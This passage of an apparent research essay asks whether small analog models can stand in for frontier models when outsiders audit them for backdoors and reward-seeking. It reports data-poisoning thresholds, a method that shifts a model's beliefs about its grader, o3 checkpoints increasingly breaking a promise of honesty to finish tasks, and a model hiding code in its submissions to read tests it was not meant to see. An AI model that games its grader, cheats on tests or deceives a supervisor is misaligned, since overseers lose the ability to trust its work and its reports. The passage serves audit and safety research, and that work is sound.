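| Seven steering vectors in Llama 3 | 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 |
| Number of documents needed for a backdoor | 0.6 billion | 13 billion | 22 |

An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. Only the poisoning result covers a size difference as large as 20 times.

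Steering also requires access to the larger model's internal activity. An outsider could find a useful vector in an analog, but only the company could translate it and try it on the frontier model. Translation would probably be easier from an analog than from an unrelated public model, since the analog would share the frontier model's architecture and training data, and presumably its vocabulary. However, Oozeer and colleagues successfully moved a vector from Qwen to Llama, which suggests that a shared origin isn't always necessary.

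### What it takes to attack a model

The number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changed with model size, so this is one of the findings more likely to hold for frontier models. If 250 planted documents are enough to affect a model of any size, they should affect both a frontier model and a small analog trained on the same data. Outsiders could then look for the backdoor in the analog, where they have the weights and testing takes little compute.

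This works only if the analog's training data includes the planted documents. If the developer kept to the $92,759 budget and trained the analog on a random 1/120 of the corpus, that sample would contain about two of the 250. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 weren't enough to create a backdoor. So a cheap analog could pass an audit while the frontier model had the backdoor.

Other findings about attacks and defences vary more with model size. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether poison survives later training better in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's defence, which suppresses medical knowledge, would have seemed barely worth using if they had tested it only on their smallest model.

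### Weaker models trained on the same examples

Chen and colleagues tested something close to a same-data proxy when they tried to predict which fine-tuning datasets would misalign a model. They gave one forecaster a table of results for weaker models fine-tuned on a dataset and asked it to predict the result for a stronger model, such as GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the same dataset.

The structured forecaster, which used a model to read the data and score how corrupting it was, did better on every measure, without results from any model on that dataset. For this kind of failure, reading the data well was more useful than trying it on weaker models. This counts against the view that a proxy can replace disclosure, and in favour of giving outsiders the fine-tuning data even if they get no weights.

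However, the test was somewhat unfair to proxies. The weaker models came from various families and shared only fine-tuning data with the target, whereas an analog would also share pretraining data. A language model also had to interpret the table of outcomes, and it may have done so badly. The structured forecaster had itself learned from earlier fine-tuning runs on weaker models.

### Goals learned from a grader

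When a model is fine-tuned on examples, someone can at least read the examples. Reinforcement learning relies instead on a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. A model may learn to do the task properly or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they change those beliefs:

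1. They generate thousands of articles, memos and style guides about a world in which the grader prefers one way of writing Python code and users prefer another. They generate a matching set with the preferences swapped.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, which comes to about 20 million tokens per copy.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

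If R₁ is the rate of that style when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ the rate when the users supposedly do, the measure is

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply be imitating AI behavior described in them. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

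They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
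| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during the run, more on some tasks than on others. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. These checkpoints aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, so the figures don't show how often that model would break a promise. Learning about honesty from the documents also seems to have made the models more honest in general, whichever party supposedly valued it, so the gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

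Olmo 3 is an obvious choice for testing whether a small open model would have shown the same effect, because Ai2 published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course in alignment research and did not find the effect. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.

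That is reassuring for people who use Olmo, though one attempt by one person isn't conclusive. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the trait, it may not have been able to reason well enough about its grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Olmo's full openness made the test possible, but a researcher who treated Olmo as a proxy for o3 would still have drawn the wrong conclusion about o3.

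OpenAI has also used reinforcement learning to encourage good traits such as truthfulness, and this broadly improved results on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model but got much weaker results on two other open models. They suspect their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. They can't check whether differences in data or training tasks explain the weaker results, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either. An analog trained on OpenAI's tasks would have removed one of the main uncertainties.

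### Could a reader find such a goal in the text?

In the o3 experiment, the model learned what the grader would supposedly reward from documents that an auditor could have read. It became more likely to act on that information during reinforcement learning, when the pretraining text was no longer changing. An auditor with the whole pretraining corpus could therefore have predicted some of the model's beliefs about graders, but would have had little chance of predicting how much those beliefs would affect its behavior.

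Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when this happens to reward-seeking. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model makes 1,000 successful attempts at one task, a shortcut that works only on that task can be rewarded 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread over 100 tasks, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut is rewarded about ten times, but working out what the grader scores highly could still be rewarded all 1,000 times.

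In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. If that holds for real models, an auditor would learn more from the list of training tasks than from the pretraining text. It would also help explain why a proxy model trained on fewer kinds of task might never develop reward-seeking.

Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviours a model produces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the behaviours a model starts with affect which ones later training strengthens. On this view, pretraining text could make a model more or less likely to learn reward-seeking, even if nobody could predict the final outcome from reading the text.

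Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. After reinforcement learning, the model's success rate on its first attempt at mathematics problems rose by 2.1 percentage points. But when each version had 64 attempts at every problem, the original solved more. The training had made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, and had apparently produced no new solutions. If this were true in general, auditors could look for bad behaviour by sampling many answers from a published base model. However, the test had only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.1 points is less than one problem.

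Documented training data may not be enough to audit a model trained with reinforcement learning. Some models develop strange, seemingly nonsensical language in the reasoning they write before answering. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows this drift to continue without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning doesn't. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose on new kinds of reasoning task, where the base model couldn't already produce the required behaviour. Auditors couldn't find such language in the training text, because the model developed it during training. They would need checkpoints and saved transcripts from a run that was hard enough for the drift to occur.

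### Long tasks and hidden tests

A behaviour can also be missing from a small model because the model fails before it gets that far. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that abilities grow smoothly with size, so that small models predict large ones. But steady progress on single steps can produce an abrupt change on a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p²⁰:

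| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher could measure the success rate per step in small models and extrapolate. This might forecast whether a larger model will be able to do something harmful, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will do it.

Recent examples of cheating by models involve a fair amount of skill. Højmark and colleagues describe a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation group METR. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A model as weak as Open-1B couldn't carry out such a plan, so finding no such cheating in Open-1B would be no evidence that a frontier model wouldn't cheat.

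Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to a model's internal activity, even in capable models. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of attention to grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and steering the model against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Some of the methods developed on small models therefore work on frontier models, but the researchers found this representation by examining the frontier model itself, using access that outsiders don't have.

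An analog might help more here than an independent model, because distillation could pass on some of the frontier model's habits. If the frontier model looks for the grading script before starting work, a small model trained to imitate it may do so too, and outsiders could notice this on short tasks. But the small model may copy the habit without sharing the goal behind it. It might keep opening the script whatever the grader rewards, while the original would stop once this no longer increased its reward. To find out whether the two models share the goal, researchers would need to change the beliefs of both, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and they would need the company's permission to do this with the larger one.
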